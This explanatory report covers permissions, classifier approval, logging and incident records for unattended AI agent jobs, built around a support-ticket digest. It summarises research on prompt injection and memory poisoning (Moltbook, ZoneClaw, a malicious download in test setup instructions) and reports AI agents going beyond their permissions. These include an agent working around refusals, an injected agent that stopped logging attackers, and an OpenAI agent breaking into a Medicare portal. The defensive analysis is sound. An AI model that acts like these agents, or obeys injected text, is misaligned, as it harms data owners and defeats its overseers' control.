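*Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find which permissions a job needs, although the method was built to detect malicious rule files for coding agents. The task runs once with every permission, then once without each permission in turn. A permission is unnecessary if the task still succeeds without it. A job with *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs, so a ticket job with five would take six. In the paper's test, the method flagged all 314 malicious rule files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. The false alarms matter here because a permission can be unnecessary in one test and essential in another. The ticket job's owner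 has to test it on a morning with more than ten urgent tickets, or the paging tool will look unnecessary.

### What people permit in advance

People seem reluctant to decide permissions ahead of time. In one group of Yan's experiment, 35 people each set four standing rules for a simulated assistant, covering spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

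This group blocked fewer of the assistant's unrequested actions than people who approved every action one by one. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

An unattended run would have turned out differently. If nobody answers, every "ask" becomes a block, and only those 15 of the 245 unrequested actions would have gone through. But the purchases and messages that the participants did want would also have stalled wherever the rule was "ask". In another group, a model reviewed each action and passed doubtful ones to the participant. It passed on all seven unrequested actions and three of the eleven that the task required. With nobody there, that assistant would have done no unrequested work and left about a quarter of its real work unfinished. (These are recalculations from a scripted day, and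 a real agent might have looked for another route.)

Software practitioners have clear views on which permissions are acceptable. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing if the access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
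| Less willing to allow deletion of files | 69.2% |
| Would never give access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never give access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |

These are the stated preferences of volunteers, some of whom were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so people may well allow more in practice than they say they would. The answer about email is surprising because sorting an inbox is a standard example of a scheduled job.

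The interviews also show that permissions can be too broad. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace in order to change one project, and it changed other projects too. Another person refused several requests, and the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The researchers want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against turning repeated approvals into a permanent rule, because someone who clicks "allow" twenty times may just be tired or in a hurry.

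### A second model as the approver

When no person is available to approve an action, another model can approve it, as normally happens in Anthropic's cloud scheduled tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this kind of approval as a preview in March. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code in August and announced the same change for most of its other apps in October.

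In auto mode, a classifier examines each tool call before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the owner's environment. The main model then usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a person for approval. If this happens to the ticket job at 07:03, no one is there to answer, so the job waits and its missing check-in sets off the alarm at 07:20.

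Anthropic's case for auto mode rests on four sets of figures.

| Test | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command | People blocked 13.6%, auto mode 89% | A research vendor hired by Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into recorded coding sessions | Auto mode's misses fell from 12% to 7% after improvements | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic |
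| 72 attacks hidden in material the agent reads, ten attempts each | None of the 720 attempts succeeded | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic |
| Real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged | Serious harm nobody asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones | Anthropic, with a model as grader |

The results are good, but each has a weakness. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own data. Their rate did fall from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The flagged sessions weren't a random sample, and people who choose auto mode may use Claude for different work. In the test of hidden attacks, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average even with no safeguards,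 so there was almost no room for auto mode to make a difference.

The comparison with people also matters less for a scheduled job, since nobody would have been there to read the prompt. The better comparison is with a job that doesn't have the dangerous tool. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while a read-only login allows no deletions.

The programmer Simon Willison made a similar argument on his blog the day after the August announcement. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points to the 11% it missed, and wants more independent confirmation of the claim about hidden attacks. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download program is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doesn't see how any classifier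 could catch this, because the command looks like ordinary preparation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

Little evidence about auto mode comes from outside Anthropic. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which an early version missed 81% of risky actions, though the testers had made all 128 scenarios deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier is a useful extra safeguard for a scheduled job, but a poor substitute for logins with narrow permissions.

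### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden one

Reviewing actions one at a time, whether a person or a model does it, can also miss a violation that depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

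The researchers showed 80 volunteers a mix of safe and unsafe requests. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe ones. A full log of the earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%. A redesigned screen, which combined the same facts into one statement of what the action would do, reduced it to 24.2%. The difference between the log and the redesign could be due to chance.

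The ticket digest carries the same risk. The job is allowed to read tickets and post to one channel, so it could post customers' names and phone numbers to a channel that contractors can read.

Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that needs no reader. It records where each file came from. If the agent writes a file *z'* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the file inherits the origins of all of them:

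L(*z'*) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

Before a file goes out, the monitor compares the file's recorded origins with the user's rule and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown". A gate blocks files marked "violation" or "unknown". In a simulated benchmark, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. With the gate in place, one agent carried out 5.0% of unsafe effects, down from 43.3%.

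Every ticket digest is built from ticket data, so a rule against posting anything derived from that data would have to exempt counts, or it would block every digest. A simpler solution is for the harness to fetch only each ticket's number, priority and opening time, so that the model never receives a name it could post. But without the subject lines, the model can no longer report that most of the tickets concern failed logins.

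### Permissions for the ticket digest

Suppose the team has also considered letting the job email affected customers and correct mislabelled tickets. It could set the permissions like this.

| Action | Permission | Can someone undo it? | Worst case | Limit | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Allow | No, once data has leaked | Customers' details end up outside the team | Read-only login, three fields | Revoke the login |
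| Post to one channel | Allow, with a cap | Partly: the team can delete a post, but people have read it | A false count or private details in front of everyone | One digest and one correction a day | Revoke the posting token |
| Page the engineer | Allow once per incident | No | Repeated pages all night, until the engineer ignores them | One page for each open incident | Disable the job's key in the paging tool |
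| Email customers | Draft only | No, once sent | Hundreds of people get a false outage notice | No right to send, at most 20 drafts a day | Delete the drafts |
| Change or delete tickets | Deny | Changes usually, deletions perhaps not | Customers' requests disappear | The login has no right to write | Nothing to stop |

The table includes reading because it is the one permission nearly everyone grants, and a leak is as permanent as a deletion. The denial in the last row doesn't limit the digest, which never needs to change a ticket. If the job finds tickets with the wrong priority, it can list them in the digest for a person to correct.

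Despite the cap on pages, the harness should page again if the urgent count rises sharply, for instance from 14 to 40, because a second outage might begin while the first incident is still open. The alarm for a missing digest should have its own key, so that disabling the job's pages doesn't silence it.

### Caps on retries, time and money

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failure. If the scheduler starts a failed run up to three times, the model tries a failed query three times in each run, and the database client sends each query three times, one fault can produce 27 requests. This is only wasteful for a query, but it could mean 27 messages for a post or a page. It is safer to let one layer retry and have the others report the failure.

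The digest normally takes 4 to 11 minutes, so the harness could stop any run after 15 minutes. Even a run that started five minutes late would still end by 07:20, when the alarm is due. With a one-hour limit, a stuck run would still be working, and possibly posting, while the engineer investigated.

A spending cap limits the cost of a run that loops without finishing. If a digest usually costs 30 cents, a cap of $1.50 per run leaves enough for mornings when the digest takes more work. The owner also has to know what the provider does when the plan's allowance runs out. Anthropic's scheduled tasks continue at a metered price if the organisation has turned on usage credits, which could lead to a large bill. Otherwise, the service rejects new runs until the allowance resets, so a digest may be missed.

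Any cap can also discard real work. Anthropic limits how many code-repository events can start a task each hour and drops the rest, so a busy hour could leave some changes unreviewed. The harness should therefore notify someone whenever a job reaches one of its own caps, and the model shouldn't be able to raise those caps.

### Separate credentials, expiry and a way to stop

After the PocketOS deletion, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that an agent needs its own account, only the privileges its work requires, and its own audit trail. For the ticket job, that means three credentials: a read-only database login, a token for one channel, and a key for the paging tool. None of them should give access to anything else, and no other credential should be on the machine where the job runs. If the job starts posting nonsense, the team can revoke the channel token and still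 get pages.

Separate credentials also let a colleague stop the job when its owner is away. Anthropic's scheduled tasks have an on/off switch, but each task belongs to one person's account, so a colleague can't pause it if that person is on a plane. An administrator can turn off scheduled tasks for the whole organisation, but that stops everyone else's jobs too. If the job has its own login, a colleague who administers the ticket database can revoke it there without affecting anyone else's work. Revoking the login also stops a run in progress at its next query, which pausing the schedule may not do.

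An expiry date keeps a permission from lasting after it is no longer needed. If the database login lasts 90 days, somebody has to confirm four times a year that the team still reads the digest and that the job still needs its access. If nobody renews the login, the digest stops and the alarm goes off the same morning. Forgetting to renew the paging key is more dangerous. The job uses that key only when more than ten tickets are urgent, so an expired key would go unnoticed until the morning of an outage. The harness should check every day that the key is still valid, without sending a page.

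The team should practice stopping the job before they need to. They give the instructions to a colleague who didn't build the job and time how long the job keeps acting.

### From drafts to actions

A new job can start by writing drafts, then be allowed to take one kind of action at a time as it proves reliable. A job that emails customers would at first write drafts for a support worker to check and send. Later it might send one kind of message itself, from a fixed template, to at most five customers a day, after a ten-minute delay during which anyone on the team can cancel.

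The file-damage study applies the same idea to files, using a system that holds every change an agent makes until a person accepts it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This suits an unattended run, which can finish at night and leave the decision for the morning. The system can't recall a page or an email once it has been sent, so the run needs to leave those as drafts.

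Microsoft suggests two to four weeks of review, in which a daily job produces at most 28 proposals. Even if all 28 are right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the same calculation as for correct digests. It takes about 60 correct proposals in a row to lower that limit to 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%. At 20 emails a day, even a 1% error rate would mean about one wrong email to a customer every week.

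Only drafts that somebody checked against the ticket should count towards these totals. A support worker who sends 60 drafts in a hurry has shown only that the drafts look right, and Salerno and colleagues' warning about repeated approvals applies to that worker too.

The job should also lose this permission after one wrong email, a change of model or a rewritten prompt. It should then go back to writing drafts, with the count starting again from zero. A run should only ever propose deleting tickets, because no realistic number of good drafts makes up for one deletion that nobody can reverse.

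## How can material read in the background distort later work?

A run with no right to send, change or delete anything can still do harm, because what it reads may influence the agent's later answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, describe how this happens in OpenClaw and similar agents. Their example is an email that the user never opens:

1. A periodic wake-up checks the inbox while the user is away. One email seems to come from a colleague and recommends a particular version of a program for an upcoming release.
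2. The email enters the session's context, the text that the model receives with each request. The user's own conversation runs in the same session, so the email now sits beside the user's instructions.
3. The agent finds nothing urgent, so the user sees no message.
4. The agent later saves notes from the session to long-term memory, a set of files that it loads again in new sessions. The note contains the recommendation but not the sender.
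5. Days later, the user asks the agent to install the program. The agent picks the recommended version and presents the choice as its own knowledge.

In step 4, the agent may save the material at the user's request or unprompted. In some configurations, a model decides what to keep each time the harness shortens a long conversation.

The user didn't ask for the information and never saw it arrive, and its source is lost by the time it matters. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering". If the user had asked the agent to search for the right version, the agent would probably have named the email or web page its answer came from, and the user could have rejected it. A colleague who sends outdated advice would have the same effect as an attacker.

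### The test on a copy of Moltbook

Zhang and colleagues built a closed copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, so that no real agent would read their false posts. They let five OpenClaw agents browse the copy during periodic wake-ups. All five used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and each had a different persona, from bold to sceptical.

The researchers wrote nine false posts, three in each of three fields. In software security, the posts recommended real package versions with known vulnerabilities. In finance, they promoted the riskier of two fictional investment services. In academic references, they cited papers that don't exist. Each agent's user then asked it a related question, and a language model judged whether the answer followed the false post without mentioning the risk.

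In the first test, the agent answered the question in the same session, right after reading the post. The highest rate of misled answers was 61%, for the bold agent, when a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it. The average for the five personas was 47%, and the sceptical agent was misled 17% of the time. Agreement in the comments had more effect than the author's rank, and it is easier to fake because anyone can open several accounts. Giving the agents a web search tool barely helped. In finance, the bold agent's rate rose from 67% to 92%, perhaps because a search can't settle a question about fictional services.

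The second test measured how often a false claim reached long-term memory and how often it then affected an answer in a new session. Both rates depended on how the user asked the agent to save its notes. The third test repeated this with one false post among 20, in a forum that kept growing, while OpenClaw trimmed older material from the context as usual. The table gives the rates measured without web search.

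| What the user asked | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| To jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| To save what it had learned that day | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| To save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| To review the whole session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

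The 91% and 76% therefore apply when the user explicitly asks for a review of the whole session. The rates are much lower after a casual remark. Web search lowered the 76% to 42%. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per cell, so small differences, such as the one between 18% and 13% in the fourth column, may be due to chance.

Dilution reduced the effect a lot, but these rates are for a single false post, and false claims can accumulate in memory. If a user asks ten times for the day's lessons, and each time the agent has read one new false post among 20, each occasion has an 18% chance of adding a false claim to memory. The chance that at least one gets in is then about 86% (1 - 0.82^10), if the ten occasions are independent.

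All these figures come from one model family and from the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. The single-post memory test also used the most persuasive posts from the first test. But the posts were fixed, while a real attacker could adapt them to what a particular agent reads.

### What OpenClaw has changed since January

In February, an OpenClaw contributor proposed removing wake-ups from the session transcript when they found nothing. Zhang and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because the model still processes outside material in the context it shares with the user.

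On 14 March, OpenClaw's developers added an option, off by default, to start each wake-up in a fresh session. They gave cost as the reason in their note, since a wake-up without the conversation history uses about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of about 100,000. OpenClaw's later documentation also describes how a wake-up could leave a result in the context for the user's next message without sending the user anything.

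According to OpenClaw's migration guide, the "Proactive check" that replaced the old wake-up still runs in the agent's main conversation unless the owner changes it. This is the design that Zhang and colleagues criticised, although the exact rates they reported may no longer apply.

Newer models are also vulnerable. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted claims in emails, chats, a forum and a marketplace that OpenClaw agents read during ordinary tasks. When the agent later got a harmless request in a new session, some of the claims made it send an extra copy of a message to the attacker, while others made it rely on the attacker's preferred source. The attack succeeded in 372 of 480 trials across four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. With Sonnet, it worked about as often when the agent had read the material in a scheduled run (47 of 60) as when a user had started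 the task (50 of 60).

### False statements and hidden instructions

The posts in the Moltbook test contained false information but no commands. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the model in material it will read, such as an email or a web page. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this "agent hijacking".

A successful injection can make an unattended monitoring job stop recording an attack. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of Check Point describes a firm whose agents read its security logs. Attackers put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, and the agent stopped recording their activity until it read a second hidden instruction to resume. Anyone relying on those logs would have seen no sign of the attackers during that time. Merveille doesn't name the firm, and Check Point sells security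 products, so this is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

Models differ widely in how well they resist injection. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes its own tests of current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. An owner who picks a cheap model for a frequent job should check its compromise rate first.

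Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. A job that reads a public inbox every half hour can give an attacker 15 attempts in under eight hours, with nobody there to notice the ones that fail.

Resistance to injection doesn't protect a model from plain false statements, which contain nothing for a filter to detect. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) added such statements to an agent's memory, for example that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the correct number was 20. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, and the agent's accuracy on questions about its memory fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test let through all 360 false statements.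 It would have needed the correct number to reject the playlist claim.

The attacker in this test knew roughly what the questions would be, which made the false statements easy for the agent to retrieve. That assumption is fair for a recurring job because its questions hardly change from day to day.

### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A separate session for each background run | The run can't use what the user said in conversation | Proposed by Zhang and colleagues, who didn't test it |
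| No automatic writing to memory | The user has to repeat things or save them by hand | Indirect: in the Moltbook test, nothing saved meant no later effect |
| A source label on every stored claim | Useful outside material may lose influence too | Tested by Karunanidhi, with poor results for labels used in ranking |
| Read-only access while handling outside material | More steps and longer runs | Tested by Ma and colleagues, combined with labels and a check |
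| A visible log of what each run read | Somebody has to read it | Proposed by Zhang and colleagues, who didn't test it |

A separate session keeps the email from entering the user's conversation directly, but the email can still affect that conversation through memory. Ma and colleagues started each second session without any conversation history, and the attack still worked because the agent loaded its memory files. Even an isolated OpenClaw job can have private notes, called "scratch", which the agent may update and which later runs of the same job receive.

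A ban on automatic writing has to cover more than the main memory file. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw agents could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Instead of saving notes automatically, an agent could propose them for a person to approve, but that person would have to review them alongside every other approval request, with limited attention for them all.

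Source labels are useful only if something acts on them. Karunanidhi's system used them to rank memories before the model saw them:

score = *a* × similarity to the question + *b* × trust in the source

With the product's original weights, an untrusted note outranked a trusted one if its similarity was more than 0.175 higher. The false statements had gained 0.32 by using the question's wording, so the labels made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then increased *b* until an untrusted note needed an advantage of about 0.54. This raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most outside material was harmless. But when the right answers came from outside, the ranking excluded all of them and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi develops the system, which makes these unflattering results more credible.

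A label also has to survive rewriting. If a model summarises a stranger's email and the harness marks the summary as the agent's own work, the source is lost again. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, warns that outside influence can persist after a model has reworded the text. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) recommends passing the source's rating on to whatever a model derives from it, and using the lower of two scores:

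trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

A confident tone can then never lift a claim above the rating of its source.

Ma and colleagues tested the most complete defence, which splits the agent into four roles. An observer reads outside material and stores claims with their sources in a low-trust area, but can't take outward action. A gatekeeper moves a claim to the trusted area only if it agrees with information already there or with the user's policy. A planner and an executor do the user's work and never read the low-trust area.

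With this arrangement, successful attacks fell from 372 to 6 of 480, and the agent completed the user's task in 458. In the Sonnet trials, nearly all the planted claims stayed in the low-trust area, where they did no harm. The gatekeeper was essential. When the researchers kept the separate areas but let every claim into the trusted one, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded, compared with none under the full design. A monitor that only watched what the agent wrote to memory helped little, as 82 of 120 attacks succeeded, compared with 97 with no defence.

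With the defence, the agent completed the user's task in 55 of the 60 runs where an attack would have added an unwanted action, down from 59 without it. Passing work between the roles also took extra time. These are the designers' own results, and their prototype separates the roles only through instructions and lists of permitted tools, so an owner who wants a firm guarantee would still need separate credentials for each role.

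A log of what each run reads makes cleanup possible, though it doesn't prevent the distortion. If a forum post turns out to be false, the owner can look up which runs read it and delete the notes those runs made.

### Tickets written by strangers

Anyone who can contact the support team can get text into the input of the model that writes the ticket digest. The job needs no memory from one morning to the next, so each run should start in a new session, with no access to the team's other conversations and no notes of its own. The harness can supply yesterday's count from its own records.

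The three-field version from the previous section is the safest because ticket text that never reaches the model can't carry a false claim or a hidden instruction into the digest.

If the team still wants the digest to mention what the tickets are about, a separate reading step can assign each one a topic from a fixed list, such as "login", "billing" or "other". This step has no tools, and the harness rejects any answer that isn't on the list. A misleading ticket can still get the wrong topic, but it can't add a sentence to the digest or page the engineer. Nobody has tested this exact design, though it follows the same principle as the observer that can't act.

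A filter that discards suspicious tickets can distort the count. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack, an agent using a small model behind this filter finished the user's task only 16% of the time. If the ticket job used such a filter, fourteen urgent tickets could become nine, and the engineer would get no page. The harness should withhold the suspicious text from the model but keep the ticket in the count and list it for a person to read. Ranking tickets by trust would be even worse, because every ticket comes from outside.

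When the digest repeats what customers say, it should attribute the claim. "Three customers report failed logins since 06:30", with links to their tickets, is much safer than "Logins have been failing since 06:30". The digest should count customers by distinct accounts, and a cluster of new accounts with similar wording deserves a closer look, since agreement misled the agents on the Moltbook copy most. Real outages also produce many similar tickets, so the harness shouldn't discard them.

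The attribution matters most if other agents read the channel. A colleague's assistant might read the digest during its own scheduled run and save "logins have been failing since 06:30" as something the support team established. If the ticket links are still attached, the assistant's owner can at least find out that the claim came from a stranger.

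## Who answers for the workflow, and what records are required?

Suppose an engineer set up the ticket digest in March and moved to another team in June. In August, the provider replaced the model behind it. On 7 October, the digest lists four urgent tickets when there are fourteen, and customers wait two hours for help. The engineer can point out that the job worked when they left it. The provider never saw the prompt and doesn't know what the team means by "urgent". The colleague on call relied on a report that had been right for months. Nobody approves individual runs, including that morning's.

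Each of these people has a fair excuse, so nobody has to answer the customers' complaint. The problem is worse if the job runs under a personal account, as Anthropic's scheduled tasks do. The digest may stop if the company closes the account, but otherwise it keeps appearing under the name of someone who no longer reads it.

### Four roles

A team can prevent most of this by naming people before the first run.

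| Role | What this person does | On the ticket digest |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Decides what the job is for, approves changes and answers for mistakes | The head of support |
| Recipient | Acts on the result and reports anything odd | The engineer on call |
| Reviewer | Compares a sample of results with the source | A support worker who handles tickets |
| Deputy | Can stop the job when the owner is away | A database administrator |

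The owner should be the person who needs the digest, even if someone else wrote the prompt. That person will hear when the team starts using the "urgent" field differently, while an engineer who has moved on won't. The owner should also be one named person, because a warning sent to a team or shared mailbox can go unanswered without any individual having ignored it.

In a small team, one person can hold several roles, but the owner and the deputy have to be different people. Someone who works alone has no deputy and has to rely on caps and expiry dates to stop a job that goes wrong. A recipient who reads the digest on a phone hasn't reviewed it, because people miss many errors in reports that look normal.

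The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, whom they contact next, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the digest, all of this fits on half a page.

When the owner changes jobs, the new owner should read the prompt, watch one run, replace the credentials and change the phone number the alarm uses. If nobody takes over within two weeks, the team should switch the workflow off. This may end a useful digest, but anyone who complains about losing it is a good candidate for owner.

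Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance, and to keep people accountable by defining which steps need a person's approval. It also covers technical controls and what users need to know. Approval steps work best when someone is on duty, so the advice on limits and accountability is more useful for a 07:00 digest.

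### A record of one wrong digest

To find out why the digest was wrong, an outsider needs to see what the model received and what the harness did with the answer. A run record for 7 October might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Schedule, due 05:00 UTC, started 05:02 | Whether the run was late, repeated or started by hand |
| Job | Owner, prompt version 12, harness version 31, date of the last change to each | Whether someone had changed the instructions or the code |
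| Model | The exact model that answered, its settings and the provider's request number | Whether the provider had changed something |
| Tool calls | Each query and its full reply: 100 tickets, stated total 120 | What data the model had |
| Output | "4 urgent tickets", with the full text | What the model concluded |
| Checks | Format: passed. Range: passed. Completeness: not run | Which checks could have caught the error |
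| Actions | One message posted, no page sent, credential used | What the run changed |
| Delivery | Message number, channel, 05:06 UTC | Who could have read it, and when |

The database held 120 open tickets but returned only the oldest 100, so the model never received the newest 20, including 10 urgent ones. It correctly counted the four urgent tickets it did receive. Changes to the prompt and the model since March did not cause the error, though either would have been easy to blame.

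Running the job again that afternoon might not have revealed this, because the team would have closed some tickets by then and the model might have written a different query. So the record has to contain the database's actual reply, since a summary such as "read the open tickets" wouldn't show that twenty tickets were missing. It also has to distinguish a check that passed from one that didn't run, which Wu's audit failed to do for 67 checks. The harness should store the record where the model can't edit it.

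In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a similar but longer list for outside investigators. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information. Cognitive errors are visible faults in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does, though the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

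One incident can have causes in several groups. In the example, the shortened list is a contextual factor and the harness's failure to compare 100 with 120 is a system factor. If the model had received all 120 tickets and counted the wrong field, that would have been a cognitive error. Each cause needs a different fix, and an investigator who sees only the finished digest can't tell them apart.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders can't tell from the public information whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning.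 That reasoning is imperfect evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

The list also includes random seeds, a log of changes to each model version, and the state of every tool before, during and after use. The owner of a scheduled task can't obtain all of this, because much of it stays with the provider. The provider's request number helps its staff find the relevant logs. OpenAI, for example, lets users attach a conversation's identifier to a problem report for this purpose. The proposal is untested, and its only case study relies on public information, so it is better evidence of what investigators lack than of how well the full list would work.

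### How much to keep, and for how long

Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025. Wu's backup failure lasted 60 days, so an owner who relied on a provider with that policy would have lost the evidence from the first month. The team should keep its own records for at least six months. A job that runs every half hour produces about 8,800 records in that time, or less than nine gigabytes at one megabyte each.

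Privacy is a bigger problem than storage. Full records of a job that reads email contain a second copy of everyone's email. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving complete logs to investigators who ask for them. The ticket job can avoid most of the problem if the harness gives the model only three fields, none containing names, because the record then won't contain names.

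A team can also keep shorter records for low-stakes jobs. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends closer automatic monitoring when an agent's actions are high-stakes or irreversible. It classes summarising as low-stakes and sending communications as irreversible, and the ticket digest does both. By the same reasoning, a short record may be enough for an internal summary that nobody acts on, but a run that can page an engineer needs the full record.

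### What to add to an incident report

A run record covers one run. An incident report explains a failure that may have affected many. Wu recommends adding two fields to the list by Ezell and colleagues: how long the failure was silent, and who finally noticed. Wu's own protocol also asks why the failure happened now and not earlier. A report on the ticket digest could be this short:

> The digest of 7 October listed 4 urgent tickets instead of 14, and nobody paged the engineer. The database returns at most 100 tickets, and the harness did not check the total. The number of open tickets first passed 100 on 21 September, and the fault went unnoticed for 16 days, until a customer phoned at 09:10. Up to 17 digests were incomplete. The harness now withholds the count if any tickets are missing, and the owner tested this change with a shortened list.

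The answer to "why now" shows that the team also needs to correct the 16 earlier digests. The "Silent for" and "Who noticed" lines show how well the oversight worked. If customers notice most of a year's failures, the team's checks and weekly readings are missing too many of them, even if each repair was sound.

A record of how long a failure stayed silent needs a clear start and end. Wu's longest case included weeks in which the operator knew that the backup was failing but not why. It is safer to record separate dates for the first faulty run, the first time someone noticed the failure, the discovery of the cause, and the warning to the people affected.

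Reports also have to lead to changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information about incidents doesn't reduce risk alone, and says the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. One method it covers is using language models to infer likely causes from reports. This could save time, but someone should check each suggested cause against the run records.

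### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident shows why separate dates matter. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
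|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

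(The breach happened on 18 June in UTC and in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. This is a good reason to record times in UTC.)

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

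OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If the company had deleted its run records after 30 days, a review in August would have found nothing from 19 June. Yet no one acted on the records for up to 54 days. The portal's operator hadn't noticed the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed it.

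The next delay was between OpenAI's internal record and its email, which it sent at least 29 days later, and Albanese criticised the company for it. Better detection wouldn't have shortened this delay, because OpenAI already knew. OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours for a daily check. A named contact and a request for confirmation would probably have removed most of that wait, but the government still needed several more days to tell its senior officials.

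Much less is known about how the agent was running. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* refers to both a training exercise and an evaluation. Information Age describes an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It is unclear what started the run, whether it was on a schedule, whether anyone was watching, and whether an alarm could have stopped it. The breach happened late in the morning, San Francisco time, so staff may well have been at work. The case is therefore evidence about slow detection and notification, but not about how often scheduled jobs break into other systems.

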